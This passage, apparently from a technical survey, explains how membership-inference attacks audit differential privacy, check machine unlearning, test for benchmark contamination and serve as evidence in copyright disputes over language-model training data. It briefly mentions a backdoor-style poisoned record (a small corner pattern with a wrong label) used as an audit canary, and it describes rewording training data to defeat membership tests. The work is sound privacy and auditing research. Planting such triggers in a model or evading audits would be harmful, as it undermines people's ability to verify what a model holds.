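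Models can be mislabelled by accident. Kuditipudi and colleagues used their training-order test on a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, which researchers often use to study how training works. They found that it had almost certainly been trained on the version of the Pile with duplicates, although its documentation lists the version without them.

A difference in answers doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a cheaper model, lower precision or a hidden system prompt. The comparison also requires a trusted copy of the weights, which customers of closed models don't have. They can only compare a service's answers with ones they saved earlier, which shows whether the model has changed but not whether it was ever the one advertised.

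## How do attacks measure privacy and check that data has been forgotten?

A hospital that wants to release a model trained on patient files can attack it first. If the hospital trained the model with differential privacy, there is a theoretical limit on how well any membership test can do. An attack that beats this limit proves that the mathematics or the code contains an error.

### The guarantee

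Differential privacy compares two runs of a training procedure M, on datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's data. Training involves chance, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

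Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can multiply the probability of any result. At ε = 1 the factor is at most about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is at most nearly 3,000. δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare exceptions, often one in 100,000.

The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each step goes as follows:

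1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a set length c down to c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to c, and adjust the weights by the result.

Suppose a network has two weights and the clipping threshold c is 1. The photograph of a wren on a branch has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The photograph of the wren in the ivy has a higher loss and a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). No photograph can now move the sum by more than 1. A shift of that size would still be visible, so the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of, say, 2 to make it hard to notice. The same noise could not hide an unclipped gradient of length 500. Every training step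 leaks a little, so the developer adds up the leakage over all of training to get the final ε. This is an upper bound, and it holds only if the proof and the code are both correct.

### From an attack to a number

Take any membership test for one record, and let S be the set of models for which the test answers "member". If the training data included the record, the probability of landing in S is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If it did not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

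TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on ε. If a test catches 49.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, the bound is ln(49.6), or about 3.9, and a developer who had claimed ε = 2 for that training procedure would be wrong. A test that catches 4.2% at the same false-positive rate gives a bound of only about 1.4.

These calculations treat the measured rates as exact, and *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can cause large errors. An attack that catches one member and flags no non-members has a false-positive rate of zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε, even though two more trials could overturn that result. Auditors therefore use the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate that are plausible given the counts. Suppose the true-positive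 rate of 49.6% came from 248 of 500 members and the false-positive rate of 1% from 5 of 500 non-members. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 45% and the false-positive rate is at most 2.3%, so the lower bound on ε falls from 3.9 to about 3.0.

### Training the model again and again

The direct way to estimate the two rates is to train many models with a chosen record and many without it. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, did this with records designed to have a strong effect on the trained model. The number of models limits how high a lower bound on ε such an audit can prove. With 500 models of each kind, even an attack that makes no errors can prove only that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence.

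The choice of record matters even more. Jagielski and colleagues first tried a standard method from research on sabotaging models, a picture with a small pattern in the corner and a wrong label. On a collection of clothing pictures, it gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients but added no noise. Training without noise has no privacy guarantee, so the true ε was infinite, but an auditor who trusted that attack would have concluded that the training was almost perfectly private. Records designed to keep their influence after clipping gave bounds about ten times higher than earlier methods had, and within about a factor of ten of the theoretical limit.

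Tramèr and colleagues used the same approach to find a bug. The developers of a training method called Backpropagation Clipping had reported an accurate digit classifier with ε = 0.21. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 digits and another 100,000 with one mislabelled digit added. They counted how often the loss on the extra digit fell below a cutoff, which happened for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. After allowing for chance at a very strict confidence level, they took the rates to be at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%, so

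ε > ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

This was more than ten times the claimed value. The code had divided by the batch size one time too many when setting the noise, making it thousands of times too small. A thousand models would have been enough to refute the claim, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

They had picked the digit by trying 25 candidates, and they discarded every model from that search so that a lucky result could not carry over into the final count. They also pointed out that finding no evidence against the claim with this digit would not have confirmed it, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible record.

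Some bugs are easier to find by looking inside the program. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a private algorithm on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers and compare the intermediate values. If a supposedly data-independent step differs between the runs, or one record changes a total by more than the programmer declared, the privacy guarantee fails. They checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. This method needs the source code and catches programming errors, whereas an attack can reveal a leak even when nobody has guessed its cause.

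### Auditing in one training run

Nobody will train a large model a thousand times to audit it. Steinke and colleagues showed how to do it once by planting many records together. Such planted records are called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. The procedure is this:

1. Prepare a set of canaries and flip a coin for each one, including it in the training data on heads and leaving it out on tails.
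2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by how far training lowered its loss.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If we ignore δ, a guess about a fair coin can be right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, the formula gives an estimate for ε of ln 9, or about 2.2, and a lower bound of about 2.0 at 95% confidence. The guesses are not independent trials, because the canaries share one model. The main contribution of Steinke and colleagues was to prove that the number of correct guesses still gives a valid bound. Because coin flips decide which canaries are included, the included and omitted canaries come from the same source, unlike the members and non-members in many membership benchmarks for language models.

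They audited image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. These were their results at 95% confidence:

| ε according to theory | Largest share of correct guesses that theory allows | ε proved by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

The auditor in these experiments had unusual power, since it could see the weights after every training step and choose the canaries' gradients directly instead of using real pictures. When it could plant only pictures and see only the final model, the bounds were weaker, and adding more ordinary training data weakened them further.

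The audited values are about half the theoretical ones or less, apart from the first. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, explain why some gap is unavoidable. They describe three procedures that have no privacy at all (ε is infinite) but on which a one-run auditor does little or no better than a coin flip:

- One procedure picks a random person from the dataset and publishes that person's record. It ruins one person's privacy, but the auditor has to guess about many people and has learned nothing about the others.
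- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor who runs it once will probably see nothing.
- The third takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry exactly. The auditor, who knows none of the coin flips, learns nothing about any single entry.

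The last example matters most for neural networks because DP-SGD adds many gradients together, which makes the canaries' effects harder to tell apart. Differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows every record but one, and a one-run auditor is much weaker than that attacker.

### Canaries for language models

Developers of language models have often used canaries made of random tokens, found that their models memorized few of them, and reported low leakage. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, suspected that the canaries were at fault. Their canaries consist of a stretch of ordinary text followed by a single secret token, and they tried five ways of choosing that token. They fine-tuned models on a collection of conversations without any privacy protection, adding canaries that the model saw about once each, and tested for membership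 with a plain loss cutoff. These are the shares of included canaries caught at a 1% false-positive rate:

| How the secret token was chosen | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion weights) | Pythia (1.4 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.2% | 40.6% |
| Among the rarest tokens in the data | 15.0% | 49.2% |
| Because it rarely follows the token before it | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Because the model thought it least likely | 7.2% | 49.2% |
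| A new token, used nowhere else | 49.6% | 43.0% |

On the Qwen model, changing only the canary raised the measured leakage twelvefold. A new token makes leakage easier to detect because a language model stores a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Training barely changes the row of a token that never appears, so a single appearance stands out. On the Pythia model, the choice of canary hardly mattered, so developers can't correct old reports by multiplying their leakage figures by twelve.

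This canary is a fair test of a claimed ε because the guarantee covers every record, however strange. But real data never contains a token that nobody else uses, so the canary exaggerates the risk to ordinary text and would give a poor estimate of how much of an email archive a model has memorized.

Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at a theoretical ε of 4 and ran the audit of Steinke and colleagues using only the final model's log-probabilities. Averaged over four set-ups, the audit's lower bound on ε at 95% confidence was 0.97 with new-token canaries and 0.09 with random ones. They used 1,000 canaries and made 100 guesses. Even if every guess had been correct, the bound would have been only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so this audit could not have reached 4.

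With a theoretical ε of 4, the audit proved a lower bound on ε of 0.91 when the model saw each canary about ten times, but a bound of zero when it saw each about once. Developers usually pretrain language models for about one pass over the data, so a bound of zero from auditing pretraining would be weak evidence of privacy.

### Auditing a finished model

Coin-flip canaries can't be used to audit a model that has already been trained. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, instead use random strings that are already in the training data. Web pages and computer code contain many such strings in known formats, such as file fingerprints, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format, and each had the same chance of being published as the real one. For every real string,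 the auditor generates some alternatives, ranks them all by how strongly the model's output suggests they were in the training data, and counts how often the real one comes first.

If the auditor has c candidates, including the real one, differential privacy limits the chance of picking the real one to

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With two candidates this is the limit for a coin flip. (Here ε refers to swapping one record for another, not removing it.) Using more candidates makes it easier to tell weak guarantees apart:

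| ε | Limit with 2 candidates | Limit with 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.0% |

With 197 real strings and two candidates for each, the limits for ε = 4 and ε = 8 are about 193 and 197 correct picks, too close to separate reliably. With 32 candidates, they are about 126 and 195. For small ε, fewer candidates work better, because it is hard to pick one string out of 32 from a faint signal.

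Rossi and colleagues could not find an openly available language model pretrained with differential privacy, so they tested the method on small Pythia models that they fine-tuned with DP-SGD. They proved higher values of ε with 8 or 32 candidates than with two, but the fine-tuning made 20 passes over 197 strings from GitHub, far more repetition than pretraining involves. On the ordinary 12-billion-weight Pythia, a loss test separated real GitHub strings in the training data from generated ones with an AUC of 0.718, but for StackExchange strings the AUC was 0.503, no better than guessing. The auditor also has to know that the strings were in the training data, and a string copied onto many pages would show more leakage than a guarantee about a single record covers.

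Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, consider the harder case in which an auditor has some records that were in the training data and some that were not, but the two groups also differ in other ways. In WikiMIA, for example, the members are older than the non-members, so an audit that doesn't account for age can report leakage even if the model learned nothing from its training data.

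Their remedy is to train a separate classifier that never sees the model and estimates, from a record's content alone, how likely it is to be a member. The audit then discounts correct guesses that the content would have allowed anyway. They tested this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using passages from another GPT-2 model as non-members. They express leakage as μ, the distance in standard deviations between two bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as the two cases, member and non-member. These are the lower bounds on μ:

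| Passes over the training data | Without correction | With correction (most cautious version) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67 |

The correction removes more than half of the apparent leakage at every stage, but the remainder still rises with further training. The correction depends on the separate classifier, and is too small if a better one could tell the groups apart more easily. Nobody can prove that no better one exists, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier for sceptics to try to beat.

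Their method is also uninformative when members and non-members differ too much. They compared emails from the Enron archive, which is part of Pythia's training data, with emails from a spam collection. A classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly without querying any model, and the corrected bound fell to zero because the non-members were badly chosen. An audit can also miss leakage when the groups are too similar. In one collection of wildlife photographs, many pictures are consecutive frames of the same animal, so a model can respond to a held-out frame just as it does to the training frame taken a second earlier.

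### Has the model forgotten?

People can ask a company to delete their data, and in the European Union, Article 17 of the GDPR, the data-protection law, gives them a right to erasure. If the company has already trained a model on the data, retraining the model without it is sure to remove its influence. Unlearning methods try to get a similar result with less computation by adjusting the existing weights. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training updates on the deleted records to raise the model's loss on them.

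Unlearning should therefore aim to match a model retrained without the record, rather than to get a low score on a membership test. A model that has never trained on the wren on a branch still recognizes it, and an unlearned model should too. Likelihood-ratio tests such as LiRA can make this comparison with one change: after training the "with" reference models on the record, the tester applies the unlearning method to remove it. If unlearning has worked, their curve coincides with that of the models trained without the record, and the test can do no better than guessing. The test also detects unlearning that has gone too far. Suppose that models trained without the photograph of the wren in the ivy typically give "wren" a probability of 0.40, as before, and that a company runs gradient ascent until its model gives 0.01. The loss is now 4.6, so a test that uses a cutoff on the loss would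 confidently classify the photograph as a non-member. In LiRA's units the score is −4.6, whereas models that never saw the photograph average −0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2. If models that trained on it and then unlearned it average −5 with a standard deviation of 1, the score is about 500 times as probable under the "unlearned" curve. The tester can then infer that someone asked the company to delete the photograph.

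Most evaluations of unlearning have used cruder tests. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize these tests on several grounds in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. Many evaluations train one classifier for all records to separate forgotten ones from unseen ones, and report its average success. As with the loss cutoff, a low average can hide a few records that the test identifies with near certainty. In 2024, Jamie Hayes and co-authors had already used a per-record test called U-LiRA to show that unlearning methods leaked more than the averages suggested.

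Naderloui and colleagues add that evaluators usually delete records chosen at random. Most such records leave almost no trace in the model, so even a method that did nothing could look successful. They instead test deletion on records that the model has strongly memorized. Comparing the model's accuracy after deletion with that of a retrained model is also unreliable, because equally accurate models can make different predictions on the same inputs.

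They also separate two questions that earlier tests had merged. The privacy question is whether an outsider who sees only the final model can tell a deleted record from one that was never in the training data. The other question is whether the unlearned model treats the record as a retrained model would, which only the developer can answer, by training models for comparison. A method could damage a model's answers on deleted and unseen records alike, which would hide the deletion from an outsider but leave the model unlike a retrained one.

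With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, Naderloui and colleagues' privacy test had a 1% false-positive rate and caught at least 20% of the deleted images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of short text sequences deleted from a language model. The argument that bounds ε applies here too, with "trained on and then deleted" in place of "member", so the 54% result gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.0 before any allowance for chance. They conclude that most low-compute unlearning methods do not come close to retraining. Their targets were chosen to be hard to forget, so these figures describe the people most exposed rather than the average person who asks for deletion. However, their attacker could not query the model as it was before the deletion. A customer who had saved the old model's answers would have a better reference, and could look for the records on which the answers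 had changed most.

The language models in these experiments were small because the test needs many retrained copies. For a frontier model, even one retrained copy is too expensive, which is why developers would use unlearning. A developer could still randomly choose which canaries to include before training, unlearn those, and check whether a test can tell them apart from the canaries left out. If it can, the unlearning method has failed, but a negative result shows only that this test could not detect these canaries.

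## Can queries prove that a model was trained on someone's data?

An auditor who works with the developer can plant canaries before training begins, but a newspaper that suspects a developer of using its articles has only the finished model. The newspaper must also convince a judge, despite the developer's denial. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "training-data proof" for evidence that could do so, and argues that an ordinary membership test can never provide such a proof for a large commercial model.

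### The argument

1. A high membership score is convincing only if the model would be unlikely to produce it without having trained on the article. The newspaper therefore has to show that its test has a low false-positive rate.
2. The relevant rate is specific to this article and this developer. It is the chance that the test would flag the article if the developer had trained on the same data with the article taken out.
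3. Measuring that chance means training models without the article, which requires the rest of the training data, the training procedure and the money for many training runs.
4. Nobody outside the company has the data or the procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive even for someone who did.

The conclusion applies to future tests as well as current ones, because a better score would not supply the missing models. Researchers have tried three substitutes for these models, and Zhang and colleagues reject all three.

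The first way to estimate the test's false-positive rate is to run it on articles published after the developer collected its data. These differ from older articles in date and topic, the same flaw as in WikiMIA. More seriously, testing many articles on one model doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag one particular article across many models trained without it. Suppose half of all such models give that article a very low loss, while every other unseen article gets a high one. A check on the other articles would find no false positives, yet the false-positive rate for that article is 50%.

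The second substitute compares articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, when the news was much the same. This comparison can only support claims about articles from those few weeks. If the developer last copied the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff, none of the tested articles would be in the training data, even if thousands of older ones were.

The third compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. Any model may assign the polished version a higher probability, and publishing a text also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books and trained only on sources such as Wikipedia, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability. A fair comparison would require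 replacing the name everywhere on the web and training again.

### The rank test

In Zhang and colleagues' first solution, the data's owner creates the randomness. The newspaper makes a list of 1,000 random strings, draws one, and hides it in the code of a web page, where crawlers will read it but people won't. It keeps the other 999 private. When the model comes out, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on them.

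If the developer did not train on the page, the draw had no influence on the model, so the published string is equally likely to land in any position. It will have the lowest loss of all 1,000 by chance one time in 1,000. In general, if the newspaper makes an accusation whenever its string is among the top k of N,

false-positive rate ≤ k/N

The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the training, because the probability comes entirely from its own draw. If the model happens to favour one of the strings without having been trained on it, the newspaper will be misled only if it drew that string.

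The bound requires that every string had the same chance of being drawn and that publishing the string did not affect anything else in the training data. The newspaper should lodge its list and its choice with someone independent beforehand, or the developer will say that the newspaper picked the string after seeing the ranking. One in 1,000 is the chance that an innocent developer's model gives this result, not the chance that the developer is innocent. A newspaper that checks 1,000 unrelated models should expect about one of them to rank its string first.

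Weak signals from many documents can be combined. Suppose the newspaper hides a separate string in each of 100 articles, and 65 of the strings have a lower loss than the median of their alternatives. Chance alone would produce 65 or more about one time in 570. Rossi and colleagues used the same arithmetic to test file fingerprints and shortened links, which websites had generated for their own purposes.

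Matthieu Meeus and three co-authors had proposed something similar in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), named after the fictitious entries that mapmakers used to catch copiers. They put made-up sentences, the traps, into books, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights, and could detect traps repeated 100 times. Zhang and colleagues point out that this work did not use a rank test or bound the false-positive rate, though both would be easy to add.

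A harder problem is that a trap may leave no trace. Developers remove repeated text and strip hidden code from web pages, and Panda and colleagues found, on the Qwen model, that random strings are weak canaries. A lost trap leads to a missed detection but never to a false accusation, so the rank test is valid however faint the signal. However, an author whose string ranks 400th learns almost nothing from the test.

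### Watermarks and verbatim text

The second way out is to spread the random choice over the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and whoever writes the text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the newspaper collects 100,000 tokens of the model's output, counting repeated phrases only once. If the key had no influence on the model, the newspaper would expect about 50,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 158. A count of 50,800 would be five standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about once in five million tries. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which detection succeeded with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. A single novelist's work is unlikely to reach that share except in a fine-tuning set, and the owner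 has to let software reword the text before publishing it. Neither watermarks nor canaries help with text that is already public.

The third way out, verbatim extraction, does work for old text. If a model continues a prompt with 50 tokens of an article, chance is a poor explanation, because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang and colleagues put this as a rough bound:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

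If each of the 50 tokens had only two plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰ continuations, or about 10¹⁵. Someone who tried a million prompts would hit the right one by luck about one time in a billion. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" isn't evidence of training on that text, because only one continuation was plausible. Repeating a string from the prompt isn't evidence either, because the model copied it from there.

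The formula assumes that all plausible continuations are equally likely, which is never quite true, but Cooper and colleagues' check on an unseen novel supports the conclusion. However, extraction misses most of a model's training data.

### Pooling a whole collection

One reply to Zhang and colleagues is that publishers own thousands of articles and can test them together. Banaei and colleagues could detect a collection from a few matched pairs of documents, but only because a coin toss had decided which document in each pair went into training. Without that random choice, pooling articles makes any bias clearer along with any real signal.

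For each pair of similar articles, a newspaper could toss a coin to decide which goes online and which appears only in print. The coin tosses would then determine the false-positive rate, as in the rank test. But other sites will quote the online articles, so a positive result would show that the model learned from these articles or from text derived from them.

### Near-copies

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies articles that exist in several slightly different versions, such as a news agency story that runs in many papers. A membership test normally compares a model trained on the article with one trained on nothing like it, which leaves out the case where the developer trained only on another version.

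Liu and colleagues collected 200 such families from a public news archive and fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia 2.8B, choosing at random which articles each copy trained on. They ran LiRA with a cutoff meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. When the training data contained a near-copy of an article but not the article itself, LiRA wrongly classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. On Wikipedia text with GPT-2 models, near-copies raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%. Articles with no near-copies stayed close to the intended rate in both experiments, so the near-copies must have caused the errors.

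The overall false-positive rate depends on how common near-copies are. If 10% of the articles that a developer never used have a near-copy in its training data, it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. Removing duplicates before training helped little. Liu and colleagues deleted texts that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences, retrained, and tested articles whose remaining near-copies fell below that 80% threshold. With the cutoff set for 5% false positives, the test wrongly flagged at least 92% of them.

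The exact wording of a passage does leave its own trace in a language model. On the Wikipedia text, a tester who knew that near-copies were in the training data, and built the reference models accordingly, could still tell almost perfectly whether the exact passage was there too. An outsider doesn't know which near-copies a developer collected, and can detect only whether some version of the text was in the training data, with an AUC of 0.98 on the news articles. That may be enough for a newspaper that owns the rights to every version of a story, but it would not support a claim that the developer copied the story from the newspaper's own site, from behind a paywall or in breach of a licence.

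This problem affects the rank test less. If another site republishes the page with its hidden string, a top rank still shows that the text originally came from the newspaper's article. A newspaper that gives each licensee a different string could find out whose copy the developer used.

### Paraphrased training data

A developer who expects a lawsuit could reword texts before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe such a dispute as a procedure with three parties. The prosecutor has a text and can query the model. The accused has the training data and may have altered it. The judge sees neither the data nor the alterations and must apply a fixed cutoff to a membership score.

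Their rewording program works as follows:

1. Split a document into prose and fixed parts, such as headings, citations and code.
2. Ask a language model for three rewordings of each passage of prose, and leave the fixed parts alone.
3. Score each rewording by how well it keeps the meaning, minus how much wording it shares with the original, and keep the best.

The program subtracts a rewording's score for shared wording from its score for meaning, so a rewording with 0.90 for meaning and 0.50 for shared wording gets 0.40 and ranks below one with 0.85 and 0.20, which gets 0.65. The program measures meaning by whether the original and the rewording activate the same internal features of a separate language model.

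Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model for three epochs on original or reworded texts, then ran nine membership tests that all used the original wording as the query. The tests found a signal after training on the originals but a much weaker one after training on the rewordings, although some leakage remained in certain set-ups. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that paraphrases sharing an article's meaning but few of its words caused 10% false positives at a cutoff meant for 5%. Membership tests therefore mostly respond to wording.

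Rewording the training text makes a test miss real members, whereas Zhang and colleagues are concerned with false accusations. A test that is weak against paraphrase could still be trustworthy when its result is positive, but a negative result means little if the developer had a motive to hide something. Rewording also doesn't undo any copying, because the developer must have had a copy of the text to reword it.

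### Benchmark contamination

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. If a developer trained a model on the questions, the model's score is a poor measure of its ability. Anyone trying to find out whether this happened faces the same difficulty as the newspaper.

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), Yonatan Oren and four co-authors found a source of randomness in the order of the questions. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, which means that a model that has never trained on the file has no reason to prefer it to any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned that question 18 follows question 17. The test goes like this:

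1. Join the questions in their published order and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions and do the same again, for example 999 times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published one, and calculate

p = (1 + that count) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the published order ranks above all 999 shuffles, p is 1/1,000. This is the same rank test, with the published order in place of the drawn string. Every version contains the same questions, so the result doesn't depend on how easy they are to predict or when they were written.

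With 999 shuffles, p can't fall below one in 1,000, and more shuffles require more queries. So Oren and his co-authors also cut the benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions and shuffled only within each block. For each block, they subtracted the shuffled versions' average score from the published version's score. Without contamination, these differences should average zero. If 100 blocks have an average difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, that average is three standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance about one time in 600.

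The test could detect contamination in a model with only 1.4 billion weights and in benchmarks of 1,000 questions, even when the benchmark appeared just a few times in the training data. It gave little evidence of widespread contamination in five public models. But it would miss contamination if a developer shuffled the questions or trained on a forum thread discussing them one by one, so contamination could be more common than this result suggests. The test also fails if the published order was not arbitrary, because any competent model will assign higher probability to a list sorted by topic or difficulty, even one it has never seen. And the tester needs log-probabilities for text they choose, which few commercial services provide.

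### The New York case

The best-known lawsuits over training data show that a court may not need a membership test. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times, went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. According to Hendrix (2026), *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the main issue is whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not ruled by 11 November.

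The news publishers established most of what was in the training data from OpenAI's own files. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), the Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles for which 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. This test compares texts, so it doesn't require interpreting the model's behaviour. OpenAI replies that by the publishers' own count only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles were in its training data. Ertan and colleagues note that a 2025 California ruling that Anthropic's training on books was lawful also relied on documents and admissions, not on technical analysis of the model.

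Extracted passages have a different role in New York. The publishers use them to argue that OpenAI's products give readers the articles themselves, which would count against fair use. OpenAI uses their rarity to argue the opposite. In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company's lawyers give these figures:

| What the experts examined | What they found, according to OpenAI |
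|---|---|
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI's expert) | 24 verbatim passages |
| Over 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 articles (OpenAI's expert) | None |
| Over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles (OpenAI's expert) | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Over 250 million prompts, partly to models not open to the public (publishers' experts) | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

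The publishers' experts also searched real conversations, and OpenAI reports that their rates were no higher than its own. The first row works out to 1.2 passages per million conversations. This rate describes what users receive, and it is low partly because few people ask a chatbot for old news articles. The last row is closer to a measure of what the models hold. If the share were close to 2.6% across the roughly six million articles that the Times alone claims, it would come to more than 150,000 articles. The evidence still supports the claim of training despite the enormous number of prompts, because by Zhang and colleagues' rough bound, the chance that 250 million prompts would produce a given 50-token passage by luck is less than one in four million.

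So the dispute is mostly about which of these measurements matters for fair use. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither party but argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions, which favours the measurement in the first row. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that the court let the authors pursue a separate claim about the outputs themselves, because a reasonable jury could find some of them substantially similar to the authors' books.

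### Are the weights a copy?

Extraction can also support the broader claim that the model itself is an illegal copy. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich accepted this claim for song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorized, in a decision now under appeal. The same month, on different evidence, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. US courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper (2026) tried to predict their answer in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Cooper led the study of 200 books, and Lemley also worked on it. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits.

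The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A file of weights is stable, so the question is whether a particular book is in it. Lemley and Cooper compare two cases. Anyone can produce *Harry Potter* with Microsoft Word, but only by typing the whole book, so nobody would say Word contains it. A computer returns a stored book to anyone who enters the file's name, and that file is certainly a copy of the book. They expect courts to ask where a model falls between these cases, which depends on how easily a user can extract the book.

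On this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because it can generate nearly all of the book from a few opening words. As far as anyone can tell, it contains no copy of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both. Books that come out in perhaps one of 1,000 attempts are harder to classify. If producing a book that rarely meant the model stored it, the model would seem to store the other 999 outputs too, and by extension more texts than there are atoms in the universe. Lemley and Cooper think courts will probably find no copy when extraction takes that much effort.

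The number of attempts needed to extract a passage is an unreliable guide, as they admit. A passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may still be far more probable than any single alternative, and a decoding method that searches for the most probable text will then return it every time. The same passage can therefore be hard to extract by random sampling but easy with a different decoding setting.

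If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, everyone who downloads the model, if it is open, makes another copy, even if no user ever prompts it for the book, and a court could order the model destroyed. A company could still plead fair use, or argue that a copy nobody can retrieve is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper dislike the rule they predict and would prefer one based only on what models output.

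*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that under existing law a model is not a copy of its training data, even though it encodes information about that data. By Lemley and Cooper's account, the paper compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system must interpret the signals before a recognizable image appears. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction has no separate system, because the model generates the text itself and the prompt only reveals a passage memorized during training. That reply seems right about the technology, and the experiments on unseen books support it. It doesn't settle whether copyright should cover text that no reader will ever see, a question on which the two sides largely agree.

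Cooper earlier took a broader view than the one he now shares with Lemley. In a summary on the blog The Laboratorium (2024), he and James Grimmelmann argued that a model that has memorized training data is a copy of that data under copyright law, and they set no condition on how easily the data can be extracted. The legal scholar Edward Lee would require more evidence than either view. In *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content* (2025), published on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he proposes requiring plaintiffs to show an infringing output from their own work, and says the statistical likelihood of some memorization in every model should not be enough.

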